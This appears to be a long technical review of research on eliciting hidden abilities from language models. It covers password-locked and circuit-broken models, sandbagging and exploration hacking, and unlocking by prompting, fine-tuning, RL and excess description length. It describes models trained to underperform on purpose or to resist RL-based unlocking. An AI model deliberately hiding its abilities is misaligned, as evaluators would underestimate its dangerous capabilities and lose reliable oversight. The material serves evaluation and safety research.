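None of these models had been deliberately trained to underperform. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability so they could test which methods would recover it. Some were ordinary password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a secret string. Others also needed a password, but the researchers locked them more firmly with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts on material it is supposed to avoid.

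The team tried three groups of methods without the password:

- **Prompting** included giving the model worked examples and writing the first words of its answer for it.
- **Activation steering** changes the numbers inside the model while it runs, in order to push it toward a certain behaviour.
- **Fine-tuning** included training on demonstrations and anti-refusal training, which teaches the model to stop declining requests.

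On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both types of model, and steering did not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability.

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a prompt only has to change one decision. A program is much longer, and the lock can interfere at any point while the model writes it. This probably explains some of the difference, though the experiment did not test it. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it. They also found that combining methods helped, which matters most to evaluators who can only prompt.

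### Optimised prompts against reinforcement learning

When a model isn't hiding anything, an automatic search for better prompts can beat training. GEPA, the program behind the honey prompt, normally looks for prompts that improve a model's performance. It runs the model on a few training tasks, then has a language model read the transcripts, scores and any written feedback and propose better instructions. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set. It keeps every prompt that is the best so far on at least one validation problem, so it doesn't get stuck improving a single idea.

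Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with RL on the same open-weight model, Qwen3 8B. The RL runs used a LoRA and 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 attempts on average.

| Task | Starting prompt | After RL | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answers spread over several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
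| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

RL won only on AIME-2025, where its lead amounts to about two of the 30 problems. It barely raised the score on HotpotQA and slightly lowered it on IFBench. Training all the parameters instead of a LoRA gave a similar result.

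GEPA and RL were tested with the same model, training tasks and test, but GEPA used written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, whereas RL used only a numerical score for each attempt. The RL runs were also fairly short, since other teams have used hundreds of thousands of attempts. The table is therefore good evidence that an evaluator with a limited budget should try prompt optimisation, but weaker evidence about how much RL could have improved the model.

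The optimised prompts also contain real advice about the tasks. A HotpotQA prompt that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini explains that if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the next search should be for the region. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so a good deal of the advice also helped a model it wasn't written for. This makes eliciting harder to distinguish from teaching for prompts as well. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a reasonable prompt must not itself supply the ability, but an optimised prompt may supply part of it.

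### Fine-tuning that damages reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and much of their performance depends on it. If the demonstrations contain only final answers, SFT trains the model to skip the reasoning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained without written reasoning did substantially worse or generalised poorly. It also reports that adding more training data can lower performance.

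*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide when to intervene. Training on the decision alone improved its performance when it answered without reasoning first, but also suppressed its reasoning. In one test the trained model had a macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives each type of decision equal weight) of 0.367, against 0.536 for the untrained model. Prompting the trained model to reason again made its decisions worse. Another form of training kept the reasoning in about 99% of responses, but the model did no better than before training.

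The damage can also depend on a single setting. In *GRADE* (2026), a model assessed AI tutors' responses. Turning on its thinking mode made almost no difference before fine-tuning. After LoRA training, turning it on cut one score from 0.72 to 0.22, because the model left its reasoning empty and wrote solutions to the maths problems instead of the required labels. With a larger, enriched training set, the score returned to 0.72.

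The same data can help one model and harm another. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) describes a reasoning dataset that made the 8-billion-parameter model PLLuM lose abilities. The same dataset improved the 11-billion-parameter model Bielik by 12.3% on a Polish reasoning test and 15% on an English one.

An evaluator can check for this kind of damage by looking at the reasoning as well as the score. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) measures accuracy at regular points during training, both over all responses and over only those with valid reasoning. If the model still does well when it reasons but reasons less often, the low overall score comes from the training, not a missing ability.

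### When the gain is large

Small models often gain a lot from fine-tuning, because they make poor use of examples in a prompt. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) gave very small models the same examples as prompts and as training data. Every model tested scored over 30 points higher after fine-tuning than with prompting, with distilgpt2 rising from 48.5% to 82%. Mosbach and colleagues' results at 30 billion parameters suggest that this advantage can disappear in larger models, at least with only 16 examples.

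Larger models can still gain from fine-tuning when answers have to follow strict technical rules. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), a reasoning model gave chemically valid answers 15.7% of the time with a basic prompt. An optimised prompt raised this to 50.3%, fine-tuning alone raised it to 72.1%, and the two together raised it to 97.4%. Fine-tuning added 56 percentage points with the basic prompt and 47 with the optimised one, so the better prompt reduced the gain by only about a sixth.

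Fine-tuning gains less over the best prompt when a model already follows instructions well and most of its mistakes come from taking the wrong approach to the task, since a prompt can explain the right one. The gain also depends on how closely the training data match the test. *VeriInteresting* (2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. On one benchmark, some models fine-tuned for Verilog improved consistently, while others did little better than their original models with the best prompts.

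The prompts that worked best for an original model often lowered the performance of its fine-tuned version, especially when they asked for intermediate steps that the training had not included. An evaluator who reuses the original model's best prompt after training may therefore underestimate the fine-tuned model. Searching again for a prompt after training takes little compute compared with the training.

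## Password-locked models and how few examples unlock them

In the comparisons so far, nobody knew the best score each model could reach, so fine-tuning could have beaten every prompt and still left much of an ability hidden. Researchers also know of only a few natural cases in which a model has an ability and fails to show it. For instance, some models give worse answers to users who introduce themselves as uneducated. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore created their own cases by training password-locked models, and measured how much of the hidden ability fine-tuning recovered without the password. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *Password-locked models*, had proposed these models as a hard test for evaluators, and argued that sending prompts through an API is not enough to evaluate a model whose developer is trying to game regulations.

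### How the lock works

Locking a model takes two sources of answers, a strong model and a weak one. The model to be locked learns to imitate both, through SFT on the dataset

{(x, y) : y from the weak model} ∪ {(password + x + password, y) : y from the strong model},

where x is a problem and y an answer. Every problem comes up once with a good answer and once with a poor one, and only the password tells the model which to give. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!". To stop the model from responding to just any extra sentence, Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password into 80% of the weak examples, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish.

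The weak answers came from a smaller model, usually Pythia-1B. On its own, this model often made no real attempt at the task, so the team first fine-tuned it to imitate the strong model. This setup reflects an evaluator's usual position, since people can generally produce at least a poor answer to train on.

The score with the password gives a known ceiling, and the score without it gives the starting point. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express results on similar models as a share of the gap between the two:

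recovery = (a_after − a_without) / (a_with − a_without),

where a is accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, Greenblatt and colleagues' locked model solved about 3% without the password and roughly 45% with it. Training that raised its score to 24% would therefore have recovered half of the hidden ability.

The team locked models on four main tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model | Demonstrations for unlocking |
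|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's critiques |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct letters |

The coding problems were ones that GPT-4 could solve. For the critiques, GPT-4 inserted a mistake into each of its own solutions and explained what was wrong. A locked model then had to find the mistake. Its critique counted as correct if an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, placed it close enough to GPT-4's explanation. Greenblatt and colleagues set the threshold by labelling 50 critiques by hand, so this score is rougher than the other three.

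The researchers used 10% of each set of problems to train the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% for the final test. For code, that left about 1,150 problems for unlocking and 770 for the test. Because the parts were separate, they never tried to unlock a model with problems it had learned to answer poorly.

The team also tested on MATH whether simple prompts could open the lock. They tried up to ten worked examples, wrong passwords and two well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training), but only wording very close to the password worked. They had made no special effort to make the lock resist prompting, so the test shows only that it was not extremely brittle.

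### How many demonstrations it takes

On the three tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with a single demonstration. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the work, Krasheninnikov (2024) said eight examples were enough to recover most of the performance on MATH. MMLU took a few hundred examples.

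With so few examples, the model has to be trained on each one many times. For fewer than 256 demonstrations, the team tried enough epochs to reach 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats, so a single demonstration was repeated at least 256 times. They kept the number of epochs that gave the best average score on the test problems. Choosing on the test set inflates the result slightly, but a choice among three options could not produce a rise from 3% to nearly 45%.

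A long answer is more useful than a letter because training compares the model with the demonstration at every token. The loss for an answer of T tokens is a sum,

−log p(y|x) = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), for t = 1 to T,

so a solution of 300 tokens gives 300 corrections. An MMLU answer, as Krasheninnikov puts it, gives basically one token of information.

A correct letter is also weak evidence about which of its two behaviours the model should show. The locked model chose the right letter about 35% of the time without the password and roughly 60% with it, so a correct letter is only about 1.7 times as likely to come from the strong behaviour as from the weak one. A full page of correct reasoning is many times more likely to come from the strong behaviour, so even one example can be enough to distinguish the two behaviours.

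Greenblatt and colleagues point out that answer letters are also easier to memorise than long solutions. The answers to 16 questions with four options each contain at most 32 bits of information, and a model can learn all 16 without changing how it answers anything else. Memorising 16 long solutions, however, is much harder than switching to a way of working it already knows.

### When the demonstrations are not good enough

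The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below the ceiling, even with hundreds of demonstrations. They probably outperformed Llama 7B because they could not imitate all of its errors and gave some of their own better answers instead.

An evaluator who trains a model on a weaker model's work may thus see a clear improvement and still underestimate the stronger one. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

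Good demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them well. On code critiques, training on GPT-4's critiques never brought the locked model up to its ceiling, even though those critiques were the standard for scoring. The strong model had learned from the same critiques and then gone through RL, which made it better than imitation alone could. Training on the strong model's own critiques brought the locked model very close to the ceiling. Nobody testing an ordinary model has such demonstrations, because they would have to come from a version of the model that already shows its full ability.

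Bad demonstrations, however, sometimes helped. As a check, the team trained locked models on a few more of the weak model's answers, which should have changed nothing, but accuracy rose on two of the four tasks. The effect was small, and was strongest when training lasted four times as long as in the main experiments, so it explains little of the main result. But it suggests that any change to the model's weights can weaken these locks.

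### Training on one subject unlocks the others

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of what a test covers. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on all the domains. They divided MATH by topic (algebra, geometry and problems about numbers) and, separately, by difficulty. They divided MMLU into broad subject groups. They also locked one model on both coding and maths, then trained it on only one of the two.

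On MATH, demonstrations from one domain worked as well as a mixture from all of them. This is not very surprising, since a handful of examples was enough to unlock the model's performance on the whole test. It is more surprising that, for the model locked on both coding and maths, training on either task also unlocked the other. Results on MMLU varied with the subject used for training.

The team then gave each domain its own password. With the algebra password, for example, a locked model answers algebra problems well but geometry problems poorly. Training on algebra demonstrations still unlocked geometry about as well as it had under a single password, even though the model could have learned just to act as if the algebra password were always present, which would have left geometry locked.

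Some of these separate locks worked poorly, so part of the evidence is hard to use. When each difficulty level of MATH had its own password, the model solved about 31% of problems without a password, compared with about 4% when one password covered every level, probably because it could not tell the levels apart. The locks on algebra, geometry and numbers worked much better. The model solved only about 3% of those problems without a password, so the transfer between those subjects is more convincing.

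Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that truth in general may be more salient to a model than truth about biology. If so, demonstrations in one subject mainly teach the model to answer correctly in any subject.

The locking also spread to subjects that nobody had deliberately locked. In another experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues left one category, such as algebra, out of the locking data to see whether it would make the model easier to unlock. Without the password, the model performed poorly on that category too, and demonstrations from it restored performance there at about the usual rate.

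### Unlocking with rewards alone

Good demonstrations may not exist, particularly if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people testing it. An evaluator who can still recognise a right answer can use RL instead. Greenblatt and colleagues could not get PPO, a standard RL algorithm, to work well, and got their best results with two simpler methods.

Expert iteration repeats four steps:

1. The current model attempts 640 problems, once each.
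2. A program scores every attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program keeps the best 64 attempts and breaks ties at random.
4. SFT on those 64 attempts produces the model for the next round.

The team ran 50 rounds of 640 attempts each, or 32,000 in total. If the model gets a fraction p of the problems right, a round produces 640p right answers on average. When p is below 10%, that is too few for the round's 64 training examples, and random wrong answers make up the rest. At a success rate of 3%, about 19 of the 64 examples are right. That is 30%, ten times the model's own success rate, so training the model to imitate them should improve the next round.

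The other method is an iterated form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. In each of 12 rounds, the model makes two attempts at each of about 1,100 problems. The program keeps only the problems where one attempt is right (y⁺) and the other wrong (y⁻), and training lowers the loss

−log σ( β · [ log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here p₀ is the model at the start of the round, p is the model as it changes, β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments), and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. If both attempts are right or both are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt has probability q of being right, the chance of a useful pair is 2q(1 − q).

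Both methods run out of material when the model almost never succeeds. The averages for a single round are:

| Success rate | Right answers in 640 attempts | Right answers among the 64 kept | Useful pairs from 1,100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | 64 | 352 |
| 3% | 19 | 19 | 64 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.001% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

At a success rate of 0.001%, there is about a 73% chance that all 32,000 attempts in expert iteration fail. If they do, the model spends all 50 rounds training on a random selection of its own failed attempts. Researchers call this the exploration problem. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in GRPO, a widely used RL method. GRPO learns from differences in reward between several attempts at one problem, so it learns nothing from those attempts if they all earn the same reward.

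Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques when the weak model was good enough, but did worse with weaker ones. The team also trained a model to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution when the password was missing, so its answers had nothing to do with the problem. RL could not unlock this model, but a few demonstrations could, slightly more than the other models needed.

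RL was also less successful on MATH with Pythia-1B as the weak model. Greenblatt and colleagues attribute this to a failure to find good solutions, but a success rate of 3% should provide some right answers in every round. Many of those answers may have been lucky guesses that followed bad reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a lucky guess earned as much as a sound solution, and imitating bad reasoning would do little to unlock good reasoning.

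A few mediocre demonstrations can get RL started. The team first fine-tuned locked models on 16 answers from a model somewhat better than the weak one, then applied RL. This often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than RL alone. Stopping the fine-tuning before accuracy on validation problems peaked worked best. Long training on 16 examples may make a model's attempts too similar, though the team did not test that explanation.

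On coding, the team tried a finer reward, replacing the pass-or-fail score with GPT-3.5's rating of how correct a solution looked. The model learned faster at first, but its performance eventually fell because the highest-rated programs did not always work.

Greenblatt and colleagues report that unlocking a 7-billion-parameter model took only about one hour on a single H100 GPU with demonstrations and about three hours with RL. Evaluators will probably find good demonstrations and a reliable way of scoring answers harder to obtain than the computing power.

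### Models locked from the beginning

These locks may have been easy to remove because the team added them by fine-tuning, which earlier research had found often makes only superficial changes that more training easily reverses. An ability hidden throughout pretraining might be harder to unlock. Pretraining a large locked model would have cost too much, so Greenblatt and colleagues tested this possibility on very small models, with 18 million parameters, and an artificial task.

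The task uses 32 simple functions that each turn four digits into four others. In each problem, the model applies two functions in turn to a starting row of digits. For example, fn3 might turn 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and fn5 might turn that into 0 0 7 9. A model showing the strong behaviour applies every function correctly, while one showing the weak behaviour leaves the digits unchanged for 16 of the 32 functions. One group of models learned the strong behaviour first and was then locked through SFT. Another group trained on the locking data from the start.

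The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Among the models locked afterwards, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. The objection is partly right, since a lock that has been there longer is harder to remove. But a small number of demonstrations still unlocked even the models that were hardest to unlock. It is unknown whether the same ratio would hold in a model hundreds of times larger, with abilities less clearly defined than 32 functions.

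### How far this applies to ordinary models

The main reason for caution is that the locked abilities may have been unusually easy to unlock, because the models had been trained on them intensively with the password present. On MATH, the locking set contained 5,000 problems, and the team trained for eight epochs with new answers each time, so the model had imitated about 40,000 of the strong model's solutions before anyone tried to unlock it. Demonstrations only had to extend that behaviour to prompts without the password. An ability that an ordinary model picked up from scattered pretraining text has not been trained this way, and may take far more examples to bring out.

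Greenblatt and colleagues make this point themselves and name two other differences. An ordinary model's performance may depend on its context in much more complicated ways than the presence or absence of a password. The weak model had also learned to imitate the strong one, so it occasionally gave good answers that RL could build on, whereas a real model might never give one.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the literal password with the language and notation of the problem. The locked model imitated the strong model on maths problems in English, and the weak one on problems in Spanish with different notation. A few good solutions in Spanish unlocked it just as easily, although it had never seen one during locking. However, the researchers had still designed the switch, and the model had still practised good solutions in the English format.

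The paper considers its results more informative about models that underperform deliberately than about ordinary failures of prompting, because a model that chooses to do badly can presumably give a good answer easily. That is plausible, but such a model might also adapt to the training, which a password-locked model has no reason to do. The experiments also don't cover models that developers have rigged to resist fine-tuning, or abilities that appear only when a model has access to tools.

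Later work has mostly confirmed that good demonstrations work, even against the circuit-broken locks that Hofstätter and colleagues built to be harder to remove. RL has been less reliable. Jang and colleagues trained some models to underperform in ways that RL did not undo, although SFT on example solutions quickly recovered the ability.

Other studies suggest that ordinary locks are easy to undo. Tan and colleagues overwrote one signal at a single layer while the model ran, without changing its weights. This restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs on models locked by prompting, SFT or RL, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed on every circuit-broken model. The LessWrong post *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports difficulty training locks that could survive even a little unrelated fine-tuning, such as training the model to talk like a pirate.

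The same post gives a reason to be careful about transfer between subjects. In its experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was told to do badly on olympiad maths, then fine-tuned on other tasks. Much of its maths performance returned, but only because the training had made it worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to underperform. Such training would not help with a model that underperforms for its own reasons, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise warns that the abilities of such models may be harder to elicit than those of password-locked ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that researchers who build artificial test models should also check that the models keep their general abilities and behave naturally. A locked model that fails this check may be easy to unlock for reasons unrelated to how ordinary models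 hide their abilities.

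## Measuring whether training elicited or taught an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their locked models had the abilities, because they had hidden the abilities themselves. An evaluator testing an ordinary model sees only that its score rises, which doesn't show whether training elicited the ability or taught it. Suppose two models both get 25% on a four-choice chemistry test, the score expected from guessing, and both reach 90% after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 examples. One may have known the chemistry but not how to answer in the required form, while the other may have learned the chemistry from the examples.

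Counting the examples each model needed helps a little, but examples vary in how much information they carry. The password-locked models needed a few hundred answer letters for MMLU but often only one full solution for maths, because a solution carries far more information than a letter. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the information itself. A model should need less information to select an ability it already has than to learn the whole of one it lacks.

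### Counting the trained parameters

One way to limit the information is to train only some of the model's parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained a small number of randomly chosen parameters and left the rest fixed. They scored each result as a share of the performance gap between the model before fine-tuning and the model with every parameter fine-tuned. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A typical LoRA trains over 100,000 parameters for a single large weight matrix.

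A logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, fitted the relationship between parameters and recovery. Since the counts span several powers of ten, it is easiest to write with the logarithm of P, the number of trained parameters:

recovery(P) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (log₁₀ P − m))),

where m sets the position of the halfway point and k the steepness. As an illustration, a curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 gives 19% at 10 parameters, 81% at 1,000 and 99% at 100,000. The fit held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. The counts are upper bounds on the smallest number that would do, because a cleverer choice of parameters might need fewer.

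A hundred parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits, and in practice they probably hold less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as which city is the capital of the USA, and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 200 bits. If naming a country's capital means picking one of 200 cities, each fact takes about 7.6 bits, so 200 bits can hold 26 capitals. The rate comes from whole models learning facts and may not hold for a few scattered weights in a finished model, but even the hard limit of 1,600 bits is only enough for about 200 capitals. That is far too little for the content of a chemistry course, though plenty for a habit such as answering with a letter or working step by step.

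Although a low parameter count is good evidence that training added little information, that information may still have been new. In Mehri and Schütze's experiment, the model had to learn made-up labels for six continents, such as "crab" for Europe, which no model could have known beforehand. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so all six labels take fewer than 100 bits.

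The count also depends on how the trained numbers connect to the rest of the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a very small variant of LoRA in which each trained number scales a fixed pattern of changes, and several weight matrices can share one number. Changing a single number can therefore shift millions of weights. Training 13 such numbers with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training them with SFT raised it only to 83%. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95% with RL and 84% with SFT.

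Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much information the model has to absorb under each training method. If the model makes k attempts at a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong, the marks contain at most k bits. A demonstration contains the wording and layout of one solution as well as the method for solving the problem, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of it. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it seems reasonable. If it is right, an evaluator cannot conclude that a model lacked an ability just because SFT needed a large update to produce it.

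The size of the gain from training 13 parameters is uncertain because it depends on the baseline score. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from another team's paper, and their 13-parameter version at 91.8%. With that baseline, training added under four points instead of fifteen. The gain was more convincing on an average of six maths tests, most of them harder, where the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Qwen models did better than Llama models on GSM8K at every update size. Morris and colleagues think Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would fit the idea that a model needs less training for what it already knows.

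### Excess description length

Excess description length (EDL) measures how many bits the model absorbs from its training data, without limiting the parameters. It starts from the SFT loss in bits, ℓ = −log₂ p(y|x). A model that guesses at random among four options gives the right one a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits. A model that gives the right option a probability of 87% has a loss of 0.2 bits.

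Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with a story about two people. Alice has a set of questions with the correct answers, and Bob has only the questions. They own identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer that the model expects gets a short code and a surprising one gets a long code, and the best possible length is the loss ℓ. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it. When Alice has finished, Bob can build the same trained model as hers, and she has sent

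MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ), for i = 1 to n,

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the model's parameters just before it trains on example i. MDL is short for minimum description length.

Some of those bits never became useful knowledge, since the trained model is still unsure about new questions. If its average loss on a held-out set is L_test, then n new answers would still cost n · L_test bits. EDL is the difference:

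EDL = MDL − n · L_test.

Everything in the formula comes from an ordinary training run. The evaluator records each example's loss before the model trains on it, adds the losses up, and subtracts n times the final test loss. Any further epochs add nothing to the sum, because Bob already has all the answers, so they affect the result only by changing the final test loss.

In an invented example, a model is trained on 100 four-choice questions, and its loss starts at 2 bits per question and ends at 0.2. If the loss drops to 0.2 after a single question, the losses sum to 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits. Subtracting the final loss over all 100 questions, 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits, leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. If the loss instead falls evenly over the 100 questions, it averages 1.1 bits and sums to 110, which leaves an EDL of 90 bits. The model absorbs fifty times as much information in the second case, even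 though its starting and final losses are the same.

It is more informative to repeat the measurement with training sets of different sizes. The table continues the example, with one pass through the data each time:

| Training examples | Sudden drop: total EDL | Sudden drop: EDL per example | Even fall: total EDL | Even fall: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 bits | 1.8 | 0.02 bits | 0.02 |
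| 10 | 1.8 bits | 0.18 | 1 bit | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.8 bits | 0.018 | 90 bits | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 bits | 0.0018 | 90 bits | 0.09 |

Donoway and colleagues propose using the shape of the EDL-per-example curve to tell elicitation from teaching. When the ability is latent, EDL per example falls from the start because later examples add nothing. But when the model has to learn the ability, EDL per example rises at first and falls only once the model has mastered the task.

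The table also shows why a low total is not enough to show that training elicited an ability. After one example, the model with the even fall has absorbed almost nothing, but it still answers at chance. EDL is about zero both for a model that never learns the task and for one that could do it perfectly before training. An evaluator therefore has to compare the bits absorbed with the resulting improvement.

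### What moves EDL in simple cases

Donoway and colleagues work through several artificial cases to show what EDL responds to. If the answers in the training set are random, a model may memorise them, but it cannot predict the next one. With four options, each new training answer takes 2 bits to encode, as does each test answer, so EDL is zero however long training lasts. In practice, a model that memorises too much may do worse than chance on the test, which makes EDL negative. To avoid this, evaluators can stop training when the loss on held-out questions stops falling.

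At the other extreme, one example can show how a model should answer every later question. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. If a model can already produce any of them, one demonstration is enough to specify which kind the task calls for. The demonstration uses a few bits once and saves bits on every question afterwards, which is why elicitation can take so few bits.

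Their paper overstates the case, though, in claiming that a yes-or-no label can share many bits of information with the rule behind it. Averaged over the possible labels, the shared information can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit. A single label can carry more only if it is unexpected. For example, if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, that answer takes 10 bits to encode. The error doesn't affect EDL, which counts the bits needed to encode each answer.

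Tasks made up of many separate pieces produce the rise and fall seen in the table. Suppose a task has K concepts, each training example illustrates one of them at random, and the model masters a concept after seeing it once. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits per question, the expected EDL per example is

EDL/n = (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · exp(−n/K)].

EDL per example is the gap between the average loss during training and the final test loss. It grows in proportion to the number of examples when that number is small, and peaks at about 1.8 times the number of concepts, or about 180 examples for a task with 100 concepts. The gap is small with few examples because most concepts are still unknown and both losses are high. It is also small with very many examples, because most of them repeat concepts the model has already seen and both losses are low.

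EDL is an average over the test questions, so it can hide a large change in how the model does on a rare kind of question. If a model learns a rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of questions, the average loss falls by only 0.02 bits. For a safety evaluator, those 2% might be the questions about nerve agents. Testing the dangerous topic separately would keep the other 98% from diluting the result.

Formatting can also distort the measurement. Suppose every answer in a training set begins "The answer is". A model learns this phrase within a few examples, so EDL per example may fall early, as it does in elicitation, and then rise when the model starts to learn the subject. An evaluator who stopped after 20 examples could mistake a taught ability for a latent one. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand, for instance with worked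 examples in the prompt.

### Experiments that vary what the model already knows

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that accompanies this theory, applied EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of its best performance. When the ability had to be taught, reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude more information.

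In their preview of these experiments, Donoway and colleagues report the two shapes of EDL curve in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. TinyStories is a collection of very simple children's stories, so a model trained on it should know little arithmetic. Comparing such a model with a general-purpose one would be weak evidence on its own, because the two differ in many other ways.

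The researchers therefore taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before training it on the target task and measuring EDL. The EDL curve changed from the shape that indicates teaching to the shape that indicates elicitation, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is the best evidence for the method, because the researchers set the model's prior knowledge themselves and EDL changed as they had predicted. In another control, they shuffled the answers among the training questions. EDL fell to nearly zero, so the earlier values did not just reflect how much training the model had received.

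The pre-teaching experiment shares a weakness with the password-locked models, since a freshly practised skill may be unusually easy to bring out. It shows that EDL distinguishes clear cases, but an ordinary model's chemistry ability may fall between them, and nobody has an independent way to check whether training elicited or taught it.

*Bits That Count* also reports that EDL predicts when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. LoRA's performance dropped once the model had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, or more than about 1 bit in teaching. In the invented example, training a LoRA of 131,000 parameters to absorb 90 bits would require about 0.0007 bits per parameter, so a larger LoRA would be unlikely to help. A figure of 0.5 bits per parameter would fall between the two thresholds, so the evaluator would already need to know whether the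 task was elicitation or teaching, which is the question EDL is meant to answer. Donoway and colleagues call the thresholds empirical and leave the reason for them open.

### The training procedure changes the answer

EDL depends on the model, the dataset and the training procedure. In the invented example, a lower learning rate might spread the sudden drop over the first ten questions. EDL would then be 9 bits instead of 1.8, although the model started with the same knowledge. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence on the procedure desirable because training procedures differ in how well they use data, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison.

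Batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update, has an even larger effect. Every example in a batch is scored using the model's loss before the update. For the model whose loss drops after one update, a batch size of 32 means that each of the first 32 questions adds 2 bits, and EDL rises from 1.8 to about 58 bits.

Repetition can reverse the result. The password-locked models that trained on a single demonstration saw it at least 256 times. Suppose a model likewise needs many epochs before a latent ability appears, so that its loss stays at 2 bits throughout the first pass and falls to 0.2 only later. The first-pass losses sum to 200 bits and EDL is 180, twice the figure for the model that learned evenly. One labelled question repeated hundreds of times might have unlocked the same ability with at most 2 bits of information. An evaluator should therefore try several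 training set sizes and procedures, and treat the smallest total among the runs that reach the target performance as an upper bound on the information needed.

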